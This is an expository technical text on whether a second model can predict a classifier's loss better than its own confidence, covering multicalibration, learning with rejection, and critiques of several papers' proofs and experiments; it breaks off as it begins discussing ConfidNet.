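On the bank's batch, a program that recognises hurried handwriting can forecast the reader's errors better than the reader's uniform confidence of 0.8 does. An engineer could also use the program to correct that confidence to 0.95 for careful digits and 0.65 for hurried ones. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a second model forecasts a classifier's loss better than the classifier's own probabilities do, it has found inputs on which those probabilities are wrong in a consistent direction and can therefore be corrected. Conversely, with one exception, anyone who knows of such inputs can build a second model that forecasts the loss better.

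Chow's rule compares an error predictor with the true posterior, which nobody knows. This theorem uses the reported posterior instead, so the bank can make the comparison on its own digits. The theorem also shows that a reported posterior can be unbeatable without being true, as long as it passes a set of tests that depends on the error predictors it is compared with.

### The self-estimate and the advantage

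The theory covers forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome. Let $y$ be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be its reported probability. For the bank, $y=1$ means that the reader's answer is right, and $p$ is the reader's confidence. The loss $\ell(y,p)$ must be proper, meaning that no forecast has a lower average loss than the true probability. Squared loss, $(y-p)^2$, is one example.

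Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, associate every predictor with a simulated world. Inputs arrive there as they do in reality, but each outcome occurs with exactly the probability the predictor reports. The self-estimate is the average loss in that world:

$$H(p) = p\,\ell(1,p) + (1-p)\,\ell(0,p).$$

Under squared loss, the self-estimate equals $p(1-p)$. A digit with confidence 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so its self-estimate is $0.8\times0.04+0.2\times0.64=0.16$. Under log-loss, the self-estimate is the entropy of the reported probabilities, which is why Gollakota and colleagues call it the self-entropy predictor. Computing it requires no training or labels.

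An error predictor $f$ forecasts the same loss, but engineers fit it to past cases. Its advantage is the amount by which its squared error is lower than that of the self-estimate:

$$\mathrm{adv}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - H(p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - f)^2\big].$$

The best forecast from the scan alone is the average loss for that kind of handwriting, which is $0.95\times0.04+0.05\times0.64=0.07$ for careful digits and 0.25 for hurried ones. Both differ from the self-estimate of 0.16 by 0.09, so the advantage is $0.09^2=0.0081$.

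### Calibration on many groups at once

Checks that use only the confidence will not find this fault, because the reader is calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 to rule out such faults. It requires a predictor to be calibrated on every group in a stated collection, and the groups may overlap.

The definition in the theorem replaces groups with test functions. A test function $c$ gives each input a weight between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error for a class $\mathcal{C}$ of such functions is

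$$\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)=\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,c\big]\Big|.$$

If $p$ is the true posterior, $y-p$ averages to zero at every input, so its weighted average is also zero for any test function used as the weights. A test function that gives a non-zero average is therefore evidence of a fault in $p$, and is called a witness. On the bank's batch, a weight of 1 for every digit gives an average of zero, but a weight of 1 for careful digits and −1 for hurried ones gives 0.15.

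How strict multicalibration is depends on the class of test functions. If the functions depend only on $p$, it reduces to ordinary calibration. If they include every function of the input, only the true posterior satisfies it. A model can be multicalibrated for an intermediate class, such as small decision trees over the input's features, and still be wrong about many individual inputs.

Gopalan and Hu cite a result of Dwork and colleagues that a predictor is multicalibrated exactly when nobody who sees an input's group membership, forecast and outcome can distinguish the real world from a simulated one where outcomes are drawn from the forecasts. In the simulated world, the self-estimate equals the true average loss at every input, so no error predictor can have a positive advantage. A positive advantage in the real world is therefore a difference between the two worlds.

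### The theorem in both directions

The proof rests on one identity. Since $y$ is either 0 or 1, the loss can be written as $\ell(0,p)+y\,[\ell(1,p)-\ell(0,p)]$. The self-estimate is the same expression with $p$ in place of $y$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\ell(y,p)-H(p) = (y-p)\,\big[\ell(1,p)-\ell(0,p)\big] = (y-p)\,H'(p).$$

The bracket equals the slope of $H$ because the loss is proper. Differentiating $H$ gives the bracket plus a term for how the average loss changes when the forecast shifts slightly. That term is zero because $p$ is the best forecast in the simulated world. Under squared loss, $H'(p)=1-2p$, which is −0.6 at a confidence of 0.8. A right answer's loss is therefore 0.12 below the self-estimate, and a wrong answer's loss is 0.48 above it.

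So the error in the self-estimate equals the error in the probability times a factor that depends only on $p$, and the rest of the proof is algebra.

Suppose first that an error predictor has an advantage. Let $d=f-H(p)$ be the amount by which it moves the self-estimate. Expanding the squares in the definition gives

$$\mathrm{adv}(f) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-H(p))\,d\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big] \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)\,H'(p)\,d\big].$$

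The function $c=H'(p)\,d$ is therefore a witness to a violation of at least half the advantage. On the batch, $d$ is −0.09 for careful digits and 0.09 for hurried ones, so $c$ is 0.054 and −0.054, respectively. The violation is $0.054\times0.15=0.0081$, twice the guaranteed minimum.

For the converse, suppose a function $d$ with values between −1 and 1 satisfies $\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,H'(p)\,d]=\beta>0$. Then the error predictor $f=H(p)+\beta d$ has an advantage of $2\beta^2-\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$. If some values of $f$ fall outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping them to that range brings them closer to the loss, which Gollakota and colleagues assume also lies between 0 and 1.

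For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of error predictors, let $\mathcal{C}$ contain the function $(f-H(p))\,H'(p)$ for each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$. The two directions together give the theorem:

$$\tfrac12\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{adv}(f)\;\le\;\mathrm{MCE}(\mathcal{C},p)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}'}\mathrm{adv}(f)}.$$

The class $\mathcal{F}'$ on the right also contains predictors that move the self-estimate part of the way towards some $f$, or away from it. They are needed because a predictor can be right about which digits are riskier but overshoot. For example, a predictor that outputs 0 for careful digits and 1 for hurried ones has an advantage of about −0.28 on the batch, much worse than making no correction. Moving the self-estimate 4.5% of the way towards that predictor gives an advantage of 0.0033.

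The square root makes the theorem looser in one direction. A violation of 0.1 guarantees an advantage of only 0.01, so a bank that finds a very small advantage can't conclude that the violation is equally small.

The identity also implies that an error predictor's largest possible advantage is $\mathbb{E}[(\kappa-p)^2H'(p)^2]$, which it reaches by using the true probability $\kappa$ of $y=1$ at every input. This maximum is the sum of calibration loss and grouping loss, with each input weighted by $H'(p)^2$. On the batch it is $0.0225\times0.36=0.0081$. The maximum excludes irreducible loss, so an error predictor gains nothing on ambiguous inputs where the model's probability is accurate.

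### What the error predictor can see

Gollakota and colleagues sort error predictors into levels by their inputs and match each level to a form of calibration. The table applies this to the bank's batch.

| What the error predictor sees | What must fail for it to gain an advantage | Largest advantage on the batch |
|---|---|---|
| The confidence | Calibration | 0 |
| The confidence and the scan | Multicalibration | 0.0081 |
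| These and the reader's internal features | Multicalibration, with tests that also use those features | 0.0081 |
| These and features from elsewhere | Multicalibration, with tests that also use the outside features | Above 0.0081 if they add information about errors |

The reader's internal features help when the error predictor is much smaller than the reader and could not compute them itself. For example, a small model might fail to recognise hurried handwriting from raw pixels but detect it easily from the reader's last layer. These features do not raise the best achievable performance, since the reader computes them from the scan and a large enough error predictor could do the same.

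External features, such as those from another model, experts or other records, can raise the maximum. Gollakota and colleagues describe a network that screens X-rays using data from several hospitals. A hospital with little computing power could still improve on it by using a doctor's observations or the patient's history. Similarly, for the bank's smudged digits, an error predictor that uses only the scan has no advantage over a reader that reports the true posterior of 0.70. One that also uses the amount in words can forecast an average loss of 0.094 where the words agree with the reader and 0.326 where they don't. The reader's self-estimate is 0.21 in both cases, which gives the error predictor an advantage of about 0.0135.

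This is also a multicalibration failure under the theorem, because the test functions now include the words. However, nothing went wrong in the reader's training. An error predictor's advantage shows that its features could be used to improve the model's probabilities, but the model should have found that improvement only if it had those features too.

### Forecasts at which the loss ignores the outcome

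The exception is where $H'(p)$ is zero, because the loss there is the same for both outcomes. Under squared loss, this happens at $p=0.5$, where the loss is 0.25 either way. A reader that reported 0.5 for every digit and was right on 90% of them would be badly miscalibrated, but its estimate of its own loss would be exactly right, so no error predictor could beat it.

This depends on the loss, not the model. Suppose the bank adds 0.6 to the squared loss whenever $y=1$. The loss is still proper, because the forecast doesn't affect the added term, but the exceptional point moves from 0.5 to 0.8. Every digit in the batch now has a loss of 0.64 whether the answer is right or wrong. The advantage drops from 0.0081 to zero, although the reader's confidences are just as wrong. A strictly proper loss has at most one exceptional point, so Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with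 a few losses whose exceptional points differ.

Calibration errors near 0.5 are detectable but give the error predictor little advantage. If the reader reported 0.55 and the true probabilities were 0.70 and 0.40, its confidence would again be wrong by 0.15 in each direction, but the advantage would be only 1/36 of that at 0.8. A bank with an abstention threshold of 0.55 would care about those digits in particular.

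The bank can avoid the problem by forecasting whether the answer is wrong, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The self-estimate is then $1-p$, and the factor $H'(p)$ is −1 at every confidence. The best possible advantage becomes the unweighted sum of calibration loss and grouping loss, which is 0.0225 on the batch.

### Networks with a second head

Some neural networks have two output heads. The label head predicts the label, and the loss head uses the network's last few layers to predict the loss. The theorem implies that, after training, either the loss head is hardly better than the self-estimate, which requires no extra computation, or the label head's probabilities have a fault that the loss head detects. For a well-trained classifier, the first outcome is preferable.

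The fault is also easy to correct on paper. Solving the identity for the probability turns a loss forecast $f$ into a corrected confidence:

$$\hat p = p+\frac{f-H(p)}{H'(p)}.$$

On the batch, the formula converts forecasts of 0.07 and 0.25 into confidences of 0.95 and 0.65. Near the exceptional point, it divides by a number close to zero, which amplifies any noise in $f$. With ten numerals, the formula also corrects only the confidence in the returned label.

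The second head may find little, because the last layer of most classifiers is a logistic regression on the network's features. If training has minimised the classifier's loss with no penalty on the weights, the errors $y-p$ are uncorrelated with each feature on the training data, since otherwise a small change in the weights would reduce the loss. On that data, the second head can find a fault only by combining features in ways the last layer can't. On new data, it can also find errors caused by overfitting, if its training included examples the classifier wasn't trained on.

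A second head may still be useful during training. Gollakota and colleagues compare it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another is trained to detect them. The detector's successes help improve the generator, but ideally the detector fails by the end of training. A second head might similarly steer training towards regions where the probabilities are wrong.

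The dilemma also doesn't apply to models without a self-estimate. Segment Anything, which draws outlines around objects in images, has a module that predicts how well each outline will overlap with the true one. The outline itself doesn't imply an estimate of that overlap, so there is no self-estimate to compare with the module's prediction.

### When nobody can retrain the model

If the bank rents its reader from a supplier, it can't repair the network, so a program that catches the network's mistakes is valuable whatever it reveals about the network's training. This is consistent with the theorem. Gollakota and colleagues start from this situation, in which one organisation trains a model on data it may not disclose and many others use it for their own tasks.

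But the bank can correct the network's probabilities without access to the network, by applying the formula for $\hat p$ to the reader's output and treating the result as the reported posterior. If abstaining has a fixed cost, the bank makes the same decisions either way. It does have to run the second model on every digit for as long as it uses the reader, whereas a supplier could build the correction into the network once.

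Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, made a correction of this kind without changing the model. They first calibrated, within each topic, a score for how likely an answer from the language model Qwen3-8B was to be correct. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the score looked well calibrated. They then split these answers by whether the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, considered several plausible answers. Accuracy was 50.0% when it did and 90.6% when it did not, although the average scores of the two groups differed by less than one percentage point.

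Fedorova and colleagues' procedure finds the combination of group and score at which the score is furthest from the observed accuracy, giving more weight to larger groups. It replaces the score there with the observed accuracy and repeats the search. On four question-answering benchmarks, adding groups based on the reasoning reduced the average squared error by 4.5% to 15.0%, compared with using groups based on topic alone. They also proved that extra groups can help only if they carry information about the score's errors that the existing groups don't.

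A supplier might also return numerals without confidence scores. The bank then has no self-estimate to compare with and must use a cruder baseline, such as the reader's overall error rate. On the batch, a program that separates the two kinds of handwriting would lower the squared error of that forecast by 0.0225. This gain would not reveal a flaw in the reader's probabilities, since there were none. Comparing an error predictor with a constant error rate therefore can't show that the predictor beats a model's posterior.

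One advantage of repairing the probabilities is that anyone can then compute the self-estimate for any loss from the same $p$, whereas each new loss would otherwise need its own error predictor. Gollakota and colleagues proved that a single predictor can work for an infinite family of losses, consisting of every proper loss that changes by no more than the forecast does. For each of these losses, its self-estimate is at most $16\alpha+4\epsilon$ less accurate than the best error predictor in a given class, where $\alpha$ is the weakest correlation that the learning routine can reliably detect and $\epsilon$ is a precision that the designer chooses.

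### Using the comparison as an audit

The theorem suggests a simple test for multicalibration. An engineer chooses a proper loss, fits a regression to predict it, and checks on new data whether the regression beats the model's own estimate. Gollakota and colleagues tried this on two public tabular datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They trained six types of classifier: naive Bayes, support vector machines, random forests, logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks. For each classifier, they fitted four predictors of its squared loss: a decision tree, boosted trees, support vector regression and a neural network. Each predictor received the classifier's probability and its input features.

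They measured multicalibration on 13 subgroups of the first table and 15 of the second, defined by attributes such as occupation, education and gender. A classifier's multicalibration error was its calibration error on the worst subgroup. All four types of error predictor had a larger advantage when this error was larger. Within the naive Bayes, support vector machine and decision tree classifiers, a neural network error predictor also gained more on the subgroups with worse calibration. It gained almost nothing on any subgroup for logistic regression, random forests and neural networks.

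The theorem predicts the positive correlation, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage required the input features. Naive Bayes and support vector machines often have poorly calibrated probabilities on all inputs, and a classifier that is overconfident everywhere will also have a high calibration error on its worst subgroup. Isotonic regression on the probability alone might have removed much of the advantage, but that comparison was not reported. The negligible gains on the three well-calibrated classifiers are more informative. On these tables, a second model with the same inputs found almost nothing that ordinary training had missed.

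When an error predictor gains no advantage, this rules out only faults that its class could express and its training could find. A decision tree can miss a fault that a neural network would detect. Multicalibration error can also be hard to measure. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies a common version that sums the absolute errors over all the values a predictor can output. For some classes of groups, even approximating this sum for a given predictor is NP-hard, although learning a new multicalibrated predictor for the same class is feasible. The sum is hard to approximate because the error can be positive at one output value and negative at the next, so a direct search has to try every combination of signs. The definition in the theorem uses one test function at a time and sums no absolute values, so this result does not rule out the regression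 test.

### From advantage to ranking error

Rabanser and Papernot used the theorem to link advantage to ranking error, which is what matters to the bank if it fixes its coverage. Let $A$ be the largest advantage that a class of error predictors achieves in forecasting whether the answer is wrong. They showed that the ranking error at every coverage is at most $\sqrt{2A}$. So if no error predictor in the class improves much on the confidence, the order of the inputs must be nearly perfect.

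The proof in their preprint has several mistakes, and the bound is false as stated. Suppose a reader reports 0.9 for 1% of its digits and 0.8 for the rest, but gets only 50% of the first group right and 80% of the second. At a coverage of 1%, it accepts the first group with an accuracy of 0.50 when 0.80 was possible, so the ranking error is 0.30. The best error predictor has an advantage of only $0.01\times0.4^2=0.0016$, since so few digits are affected. With that advantage, the corollary would limit the ranking error to 0.057, well below the actual 0.30.

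One mistake in the proof is replacing $(Y-h)^2$ with $Y-h$, where $Y$ is the true label and $h$ is the classifier's answer. With labels 0 and 1, the answer is wrong exactly when $(Y-h)^2=1$. The two expressions are equal when the classifier returns 0, but when it returns 1 and the true label is 0, the square is 1 and the difference is −1. Test functions that take the returned label into account would fix this. More seriously, the proof drops a factor of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the coverage, on the grounds that $\gamma$ is at most 1. But this makes $1/\gamma$ at least 1, so dropping it can make the bound too small. The last step replaces the enlarged class $\mathcal{F}'$ with the smaller $\mathcal{F}$, which can also make the bound too small.

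A weaker bound does hold. As before, let $s$ be the confidence, $A_\gamma$ the inputs the classifier accepts and $A^*_\gamma$ the ones it should accept. Because the classifier accepts the inputs with the highest confidence, $s$ is on average at least as high in $A_\gamma$ as in $A^*_\gamma$. Subtracting $s$ from $\kappa$ therefore can't make the difference between the two sets smaller, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

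$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(\gamma)\;\le\;\frac1\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\kappa-s)(\mathbf 1_{A^*_\gamma}-\mathbf 1_{A_\gamma})\big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[(\kappa-s)^2]}{\gamma}}.$$

The expectation under the root is the advantage of the best possible error predictor. In the example, the bound is 0.57, well above the true value of 0.30. The bound is most useful at high coverage, and it is useful only if the class of error predictors contains the best one or one close to it. If a weak error predictor has a small advantage, we can't infer anything about the order.

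A large advantage doesn't prove that the ranking is poor, though Rabanser and Papernot also treat it as proof. For example, a digit reader might report 0.99 confidence on digits it gets right 90% of the time and 0.95 on digits it gets right 60% of the time. It ranks the digits perfectly, but if the two kinds are equally common, an error predictor still has an advantage of about 0.065, all of it from overconfidence. A positive advantage implies a ranking error at some coverage only when the confidence is calibrated.

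They tested the link on images with a ResNet-18 network. They trained it on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to train a small neural network to predict the ResNet's mistakes from its last-layer features. On CIFAR-10, the predictor's advantage over the model's own loss estimate hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100, it grew considerably with raw softmax confidence and with temperature scaling, but stayed almost constant with self-adaptive training and with ensembles. On StanfordCars, it grew substantially with every method except ensembles.

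These results fit the earlier finding that temperature scaling left the order of predictions almost unchanged while ensembles improved it. But Rabanser and Papernot plotted the change in advantage since the first round of training, so a flat line could also mean that the advantage was large from the start and stayed constant. The small network had also learned from images the classifier never saw, which may explain part of its advantage.

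## Predictors too simple to carry their own rejection rule

If an error predictor beats a reader's self-estimate, that estimate has a correctable fault, but the reader may be too simple to represent the correction. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) bases its case for a separate rejection function on this limitation. When the main predictor comes from a restricted family, such as linear functions, the best inputs to reject may not be the ones on which it has low confidence.

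### The predictor-rejector loss

Suppose there are two labels, −1 and +1. The predictor $h$ outputs a number whose sign gives the label and whose size gives the confidence. A second function $r$, the rejector, decides whether to answer: the system returns the label if $r(x)>0$ and abstains otherwise. The predictor-rejector loss is

$$L(h,r,x,y)=\mathbf 1[y\,h(x)\le 0]\;\mathbf 1[r(x)>0]+c\;\mathbf 1[r(x)\le 0].$$

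The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and $c$ for abstaining, as in Chow's work, but the predictor $h$ and the rejector $r$ come from separate families of functions, and the designer looks for the pair with the lowest average loss. A confidence threshold is the special case $r(x)=|h(x)|-\gamma$. If $h(x)$ equals $\eta(x)-\tfrac12$, where $\eta$ is the true posterior of +1, then setting $\gamma=\tfrac12-c$ gives Chow's rule and a separate rejector adds nothing. For other predictors, a confidence threshold can be too restrictive.

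Cortes and colleagues illustrated this with a one-dimensional sketch, to which we can add numbers. Let $x$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let each abstention incur a loss of $c=0.2$. Below 0.4, 55% of labels are negative. Above 0.4, all are positive. Among predictors of the form $x-\theta$, the most accurate is $x-0.4$, which is wrong on 45% of inputs below 0.4 and on none above, so its average loss is 0.18 if it always answers. The rejector $r(x)=x-0.4$ abstains on everything below 0.4 and lowers the loss to $0.4\times0.2=0.08$, which is Chow's bound.

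A threshold on $|x-0.4|$ has to reject equally far on both sides of 0.4. For $\gamma$ up to 0.4, its loss is

$$0.45\,(0.4-\gamma)+0.2\times2\gamma=0.18-0.05\gamma.$$

The best choice is $\gamma=0.4$, which rejects every input from 0 to 0.8 at a loss of 0.16. Half of the rejected inputs are ones the predictor always gets right.

### What the one-dimensional example leaves open

A much smaller change than adding a second model would also reach 0.08. The predictor has the same confidence on the inputs 0.2 and 0.6, although it is right 55% of the time on the first and always right on the second. Their signed scores, however, are −0.2 and 0.2. Recalibrating the signed score gives an accuracy of 55% for every negative score and 100% for every positive one, which identifies exactly the right inputs to reject. Separate thresholds for the two predicted labels, as Fumera and colleagues proposed in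 2000, would do the same.

The designer could also move the predictor's threshold to 0. The predictor $h(x)=x$ answers "positive" everywhere, and rejecting when $|x|\le0.4$ again gives a loss of 0.08. Training for accuracy alone would not find this predictor, because its loss without rejection is 0.22 instead of 0.18. In one dimension, some function of the signed score always gives the best rejection rule, because the score $x-0.4$ determines $x$.

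*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) repeats the claim that confidence-based abstention is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is the Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest possible error. The example shows that the predictor's score must meet this condition, not just its labels. The predictor $x-0.4$ returns the more probable label everywhere, yet thresholding its confidence gives twice the minimum loss.

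### A direction the score does not record

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives a two-dimensional example that is harder to repair. Inputs are uniformly distributed on a disc of radius 1. One straight line separates a region where labels are coin flips from a region where they are certain, and another line separates the two labels within the certain region.

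Suppose the bank's reader has to tell 1s from 7s. The horizontal coordinate $u$ measures how much a digit looks like a 7, and the vertical coordinate $v$ measures how dark the ink is. Dark digits ($v>0$) are 7s when $u>0$ and 1s when $u<0$. Faint digits are equally likely to be either. A linear reader that uses $u$ as its score returns the best label everywhere and has an error rate of 25%.

At every value of $u$, half the digits are faint, so the reader is right 75% of the time whatever its score. At $c=0.2$, the expected loss is 0.25 for answering and 0.20 for abstaining, so the best rule based on the score sends every digit to the clerk. The rejector $r=v$, also linear, sends only the faint digits and halves the expected loss to 0.10. Recalibration cannot help, because the calibration curve is flat and the problem is entirely grouping loss.

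Choosing another linear score would not help either. A function of one linear score can only divide the disc into parallel strips, while the best rule needs to divide it into two quarters and a half. More data would not help the reader. If the bank fitted a logistic regression to both coordinates, the weight on $v$ would be zero, because darkness affects how reliable the label is but makes neither label more likely.

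Mao and colleagues used the example to argue against a different design, a classifier with an additional class for "abstain", which it returns when that class has the highest score. They showed that linear scores cannot reproduce the best rule in this design either. But their proof requires every linear function to have a weight vector of length one. Without that requirement, the designer could use label scores of $\pm\epsilon u$ and an abstention score of $-v$. The classifier would then abstain in the wedge $-v\ge\epsilon|u|$, which approaches the faint half of the disc as $\epsilon$ shrinks. The example is therefore stronger evidence against thresholding the reader's confidence than against adding a class.

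### Training the pair together

The predictor-rejector loss jumps wherever $h$ or $r$ changes sign, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Cortes and colleagues replaced it with a convex upper bound,

$$\max\Big\{1+\tfrac12\big(r(x)-y\,h(x)\big),\;\;c\Big(1-\tfrac{r(x)}{1-2c}\Big),\;\;0\Big\},$$

and proved that, with no restriction on the functions, the pair that minimises it makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. They tested it on seven small public datasets against a classifier that abstains below a confidence threshold. At $c=0.25$, the pair had a lower average loss on six of them, and the difference was statistically significant on five. On the skin dataset, the loss fell from 0.158 to 0.043. On the liver dataset, the pair rejected 98% of inputs and had a loss of 0.248, hardly better than the 0.25 for rejecting everything.

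These gains don't isolate the value of a separate rejector, because the pair also used a different predictor. The baseline was trained with the double hinge loss, which is not designed to produce probabilities, and Cortes and colleagues did not recalibrate its scores. They did adjust its threshold so that both methods rejected the same number of inputs, and reported more errors for the baseline on every dataset. At least one of these figures must be wrong. On the australian dataset, the baseline's error on accepted inputs reportedly rose from 8.1% to 34.9% when its rejection rate was raised from 13.6% to 17.2%. Rejecting more inputs creates no new errors, so the error rate could not have risen above about 10%.

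### More than two classes

In *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) found that this kind of joint training is much harder to justify with more than two classes. They asked when a training loss is consistent, meaning that it leads to Chow's rule given unlimited data and unrestricted functions. For this to happen, the rejector must change sign exactly where the largest posterior equals $1-c$. With two classes, the largest posterior determines the other one, but with ten, the remaining probability can be divided in many ways. Most joint losses depend on how it is divided, although Chow's rule uses only the largest posterior.

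For a natural extension of the two-class method, based on exponential losses, Ni and colleagues calculated the ratio of two tuning constants that would place the boundary correctly. If the remaining probability is all on one label, the ratio must be $2\sqrt{(1-c)/c}$. If it is spread evenly over the other $K-1$ labels, the ratio must be

$$(K-2)+2\sqrt{(K-1)\,\frac{1-c}{c}}.$$

With $K=2$ the two values are equal. With ten digit classes and $c=0.2$, they are 4 and 20. Choosing 4 makes the rejector abstain on some digits it should answer, while choosing 20 makes it answer some digits it should reject.

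Thresholding the softmax confidence avoids this problem. Ni and colleagues proved that if a classifier's average log-loss is $\delta$ above the lowest possible, the risk of this plug-in rule is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ above that of Chow's rule. An excess log-loss of 0.005 therefore limits the excess risk to 0.10. The classifier also needs no retraining when $c$ changes.

The comparison used five public datasets and neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. Softmax confidence matched or beat the alternatives on all five datasets. Joint training was less stable. On the yeast dataset, which has ten classes, the jointly trained model rejected every test input even at $c=0.4$, while the softmax rule accepted some inputs, with 76.6% accuracy on those.

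These results don't refute the argument of Cortes and colleagues, because the guarantee is useful only if the classifier's log-loss can get close to the lowest possible. A logistic regression on the disc has an excess log-loss of at least 0.21, however much data it gets. The bound therefore allows an excess cost of about 0.65, which is too loose to be useful for a rule whose actual excess is 0.10. Ni and colleagues also left open whether some other joint loss might be consistent when there are several classes.

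### Fixing the predictor first

Mao and colleagues found three such losses. One uses the mean absolute error, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. Its lowest expected value is one minus the largest posterior, so it no longer depends on how the remaining probability is divided. But this loss is hard to optimise, and the other two also have practical drawbacks.

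Their second proposal avoids joint training. The engineer first trains an ordinary classifier with log-loss, then freezes it and trains only the rejector. On an input where the classifier's correctness probability is $\kappa(x)$, the rejector's expected training loss, in the version they tested, is

$$(1-\kappa(x))\,e^{r(x)}+c\,e^{-r(x)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $r(x)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{c}{1-\kappa(x)}$, which is positive exactly when the chance of error, $1-\kappa(x)$, is below $c$. For the bank's smudged digits, with an error probability of 0.30 and $c=0.25$, $r(x)$ is about −0.09, so the system abstains. The error probability can be recovered from the ideal rejector as $1-\kappa(x)=c\,e^{-2r(x)}$, so the ideal rejector is equivalent to an error predictor.

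In 2023, Mao and colleagues compared both proposals with two earlier methods that add a class for abstention. They used networks of 28 to 34 layers on the two CIFAR sets and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The table gives average losses as percentages.

| Dataset | Cost of abstaining | Better of the two earlier methods | Joint training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3 | 1.61 | 2.22 | 0.94 |
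| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 3.62 | 3.64 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | 10.40 | 14.99 | 9.23 |

Two-stage training had the lowest loss each time. On CIFAR-100, joint training did no better than a system that always abstains, which would have a loss of 15. Mao and colleagues did not test a threshold on the first-stage classifier's softmax confidence, which would have required no further training. They cited an earlier study in which confidence thresholds did worse than methods with an additional class. Their own results therefore show that the two-stage method beat other specialised training methods, but not that its rejector improved on the classifier's reported posterior.

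Freezing the predictor before choosing the rejector can also increase the expected loss when the predictor's family is restricted. Suppose inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$, and labels are negative below 0.3, positive from 0.3 to 0.4, 70% negative from 0.4 to 0.8, and positive above 0.8. The most accurate single cut-off is 0.8. At $c=0.2$, the best rejector for that predictor abstains from 0.3 to 0.8, for an expected loss of 0.10. A designer who chose the predictor and rejector together would put the cut-off at 0.3 and abstain only from 0.4 to 0.8, for an expected loss of 0.08. The first cut-off does worse because it was chosen partly to reduce errors between 0.4 and 0.8, where the system abstains anyway.

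Training the predictor and rejector together carries a different risk. *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (2023), which deals with numerical predictions, warns that a predictor fitted only to accepted inputs can overfit the wrong subset or settle in a poor local optimum. If the rejector initially excludes a group of inputs that the predictor could learn, the predictor may never learn them, and the rejector may then keep excluding them.

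### Large networks

Neural networks can represent the rule that the linear reader could not. On the disc, the best probability of "7" based on shape alone is 0.75 on the right and 0.25 on the left. A test function that is 1 where $u$ and $v$ have the same sign and −1 elsewhere has an average product of 0.25 with the errors in these probabilities. Adding 0.25 times this function to the probabilities makes them exact and lowers the average squared error by 0.0625, the entire grouping loss. A linear model cannot add such a term, but a network needs only a few more units to approximate it.

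*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) generalises this argument. If a test function's average product with the errors is $\beta$, adding $\beta$ times the function lowers the average squared error by at least $\beta^2$. Suppose neither better training nor a few more units could lower a network's squared error by $\beta^2$. Then no test function those units can compute has an average product with the errors above $\beta$, and a small rejector with the same inputs would have little to correct.

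The premise concerns error on the whole distribution, which can be high even when training error is low. A large network can memorise its training labels and still produce poor probabilities on new inputs. An error predictor may then improve on the network, but the reason is overfitting or limited data rather than the lack of the right function in the network's family. The original argument still applies to linear models, small decision trees and networks that have to fit on cheap hardware.

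In *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2024) applied a separate rejector to MT5 XXL, a large language model that rewrote sentences from Wikipedia so that each made sense on its own. They judged 2,000 of its outputs by hand, found 89% acceptable, and trained a second large language model on these judgements with a loss similar to the one in the two-stage method. With this rejector, the system answered 88.1% of inputs with an error rate of 5.1%. The closest baseline answered about 64% at the same error rate, and thresholding MT5's own probability for its output did worse than that.

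That baseline was also a second model, with the same architecture and the same judgements, but Mohri and colleagues trained it with ordinary cross-entropy. The gap of 24 percentage points therefore comes from how they trained the rejector. They had only 220 unacceptable outputs for training and testing combined. The comparison with MT5's own probability doesn't show that the network was too simple either. A sentence can have many acceptable rewrites, and the model divides its probability among them, so a low probability for one rewrite doesn't mean it is likely to be wrong.

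## Learned error predictors against softmax confidence in image and tabular classifiers

Image classifiers offer a fairer test than sentence rewriting of whether a second model can improve on softmax confidence, because each photograph in a benchmark such as CIFAR-10 has one correct label. Early results favoured the second model, but larger comparisons between 2022 and 2024 mostly favoured softmax. The biggest gains since then have come from models working on tasks they were not trained for.

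### ConfidNet's early gains

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) attached a small network, ConfidNet, to the last-layer features of a trained classifier. ConfidNet predicts the probability the classifier gave the true label. If that probability is above one half, the classifier's answer must be right, because no other label can have more. If it is below $1/K$ for $K$ classes, the answer must be wrong, because some other label has more. The classifier stayed frozen, so ConfidNet and softmax ranked the same set of answers.

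The datasets included MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CamVid, in which the classifier labels every pixel of a road scene. The table gives the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is roughly the share of flagged answers that are wrong, averaged over all flagging thresholds. The last column is for a version of ConfidNet trained on held-out images.

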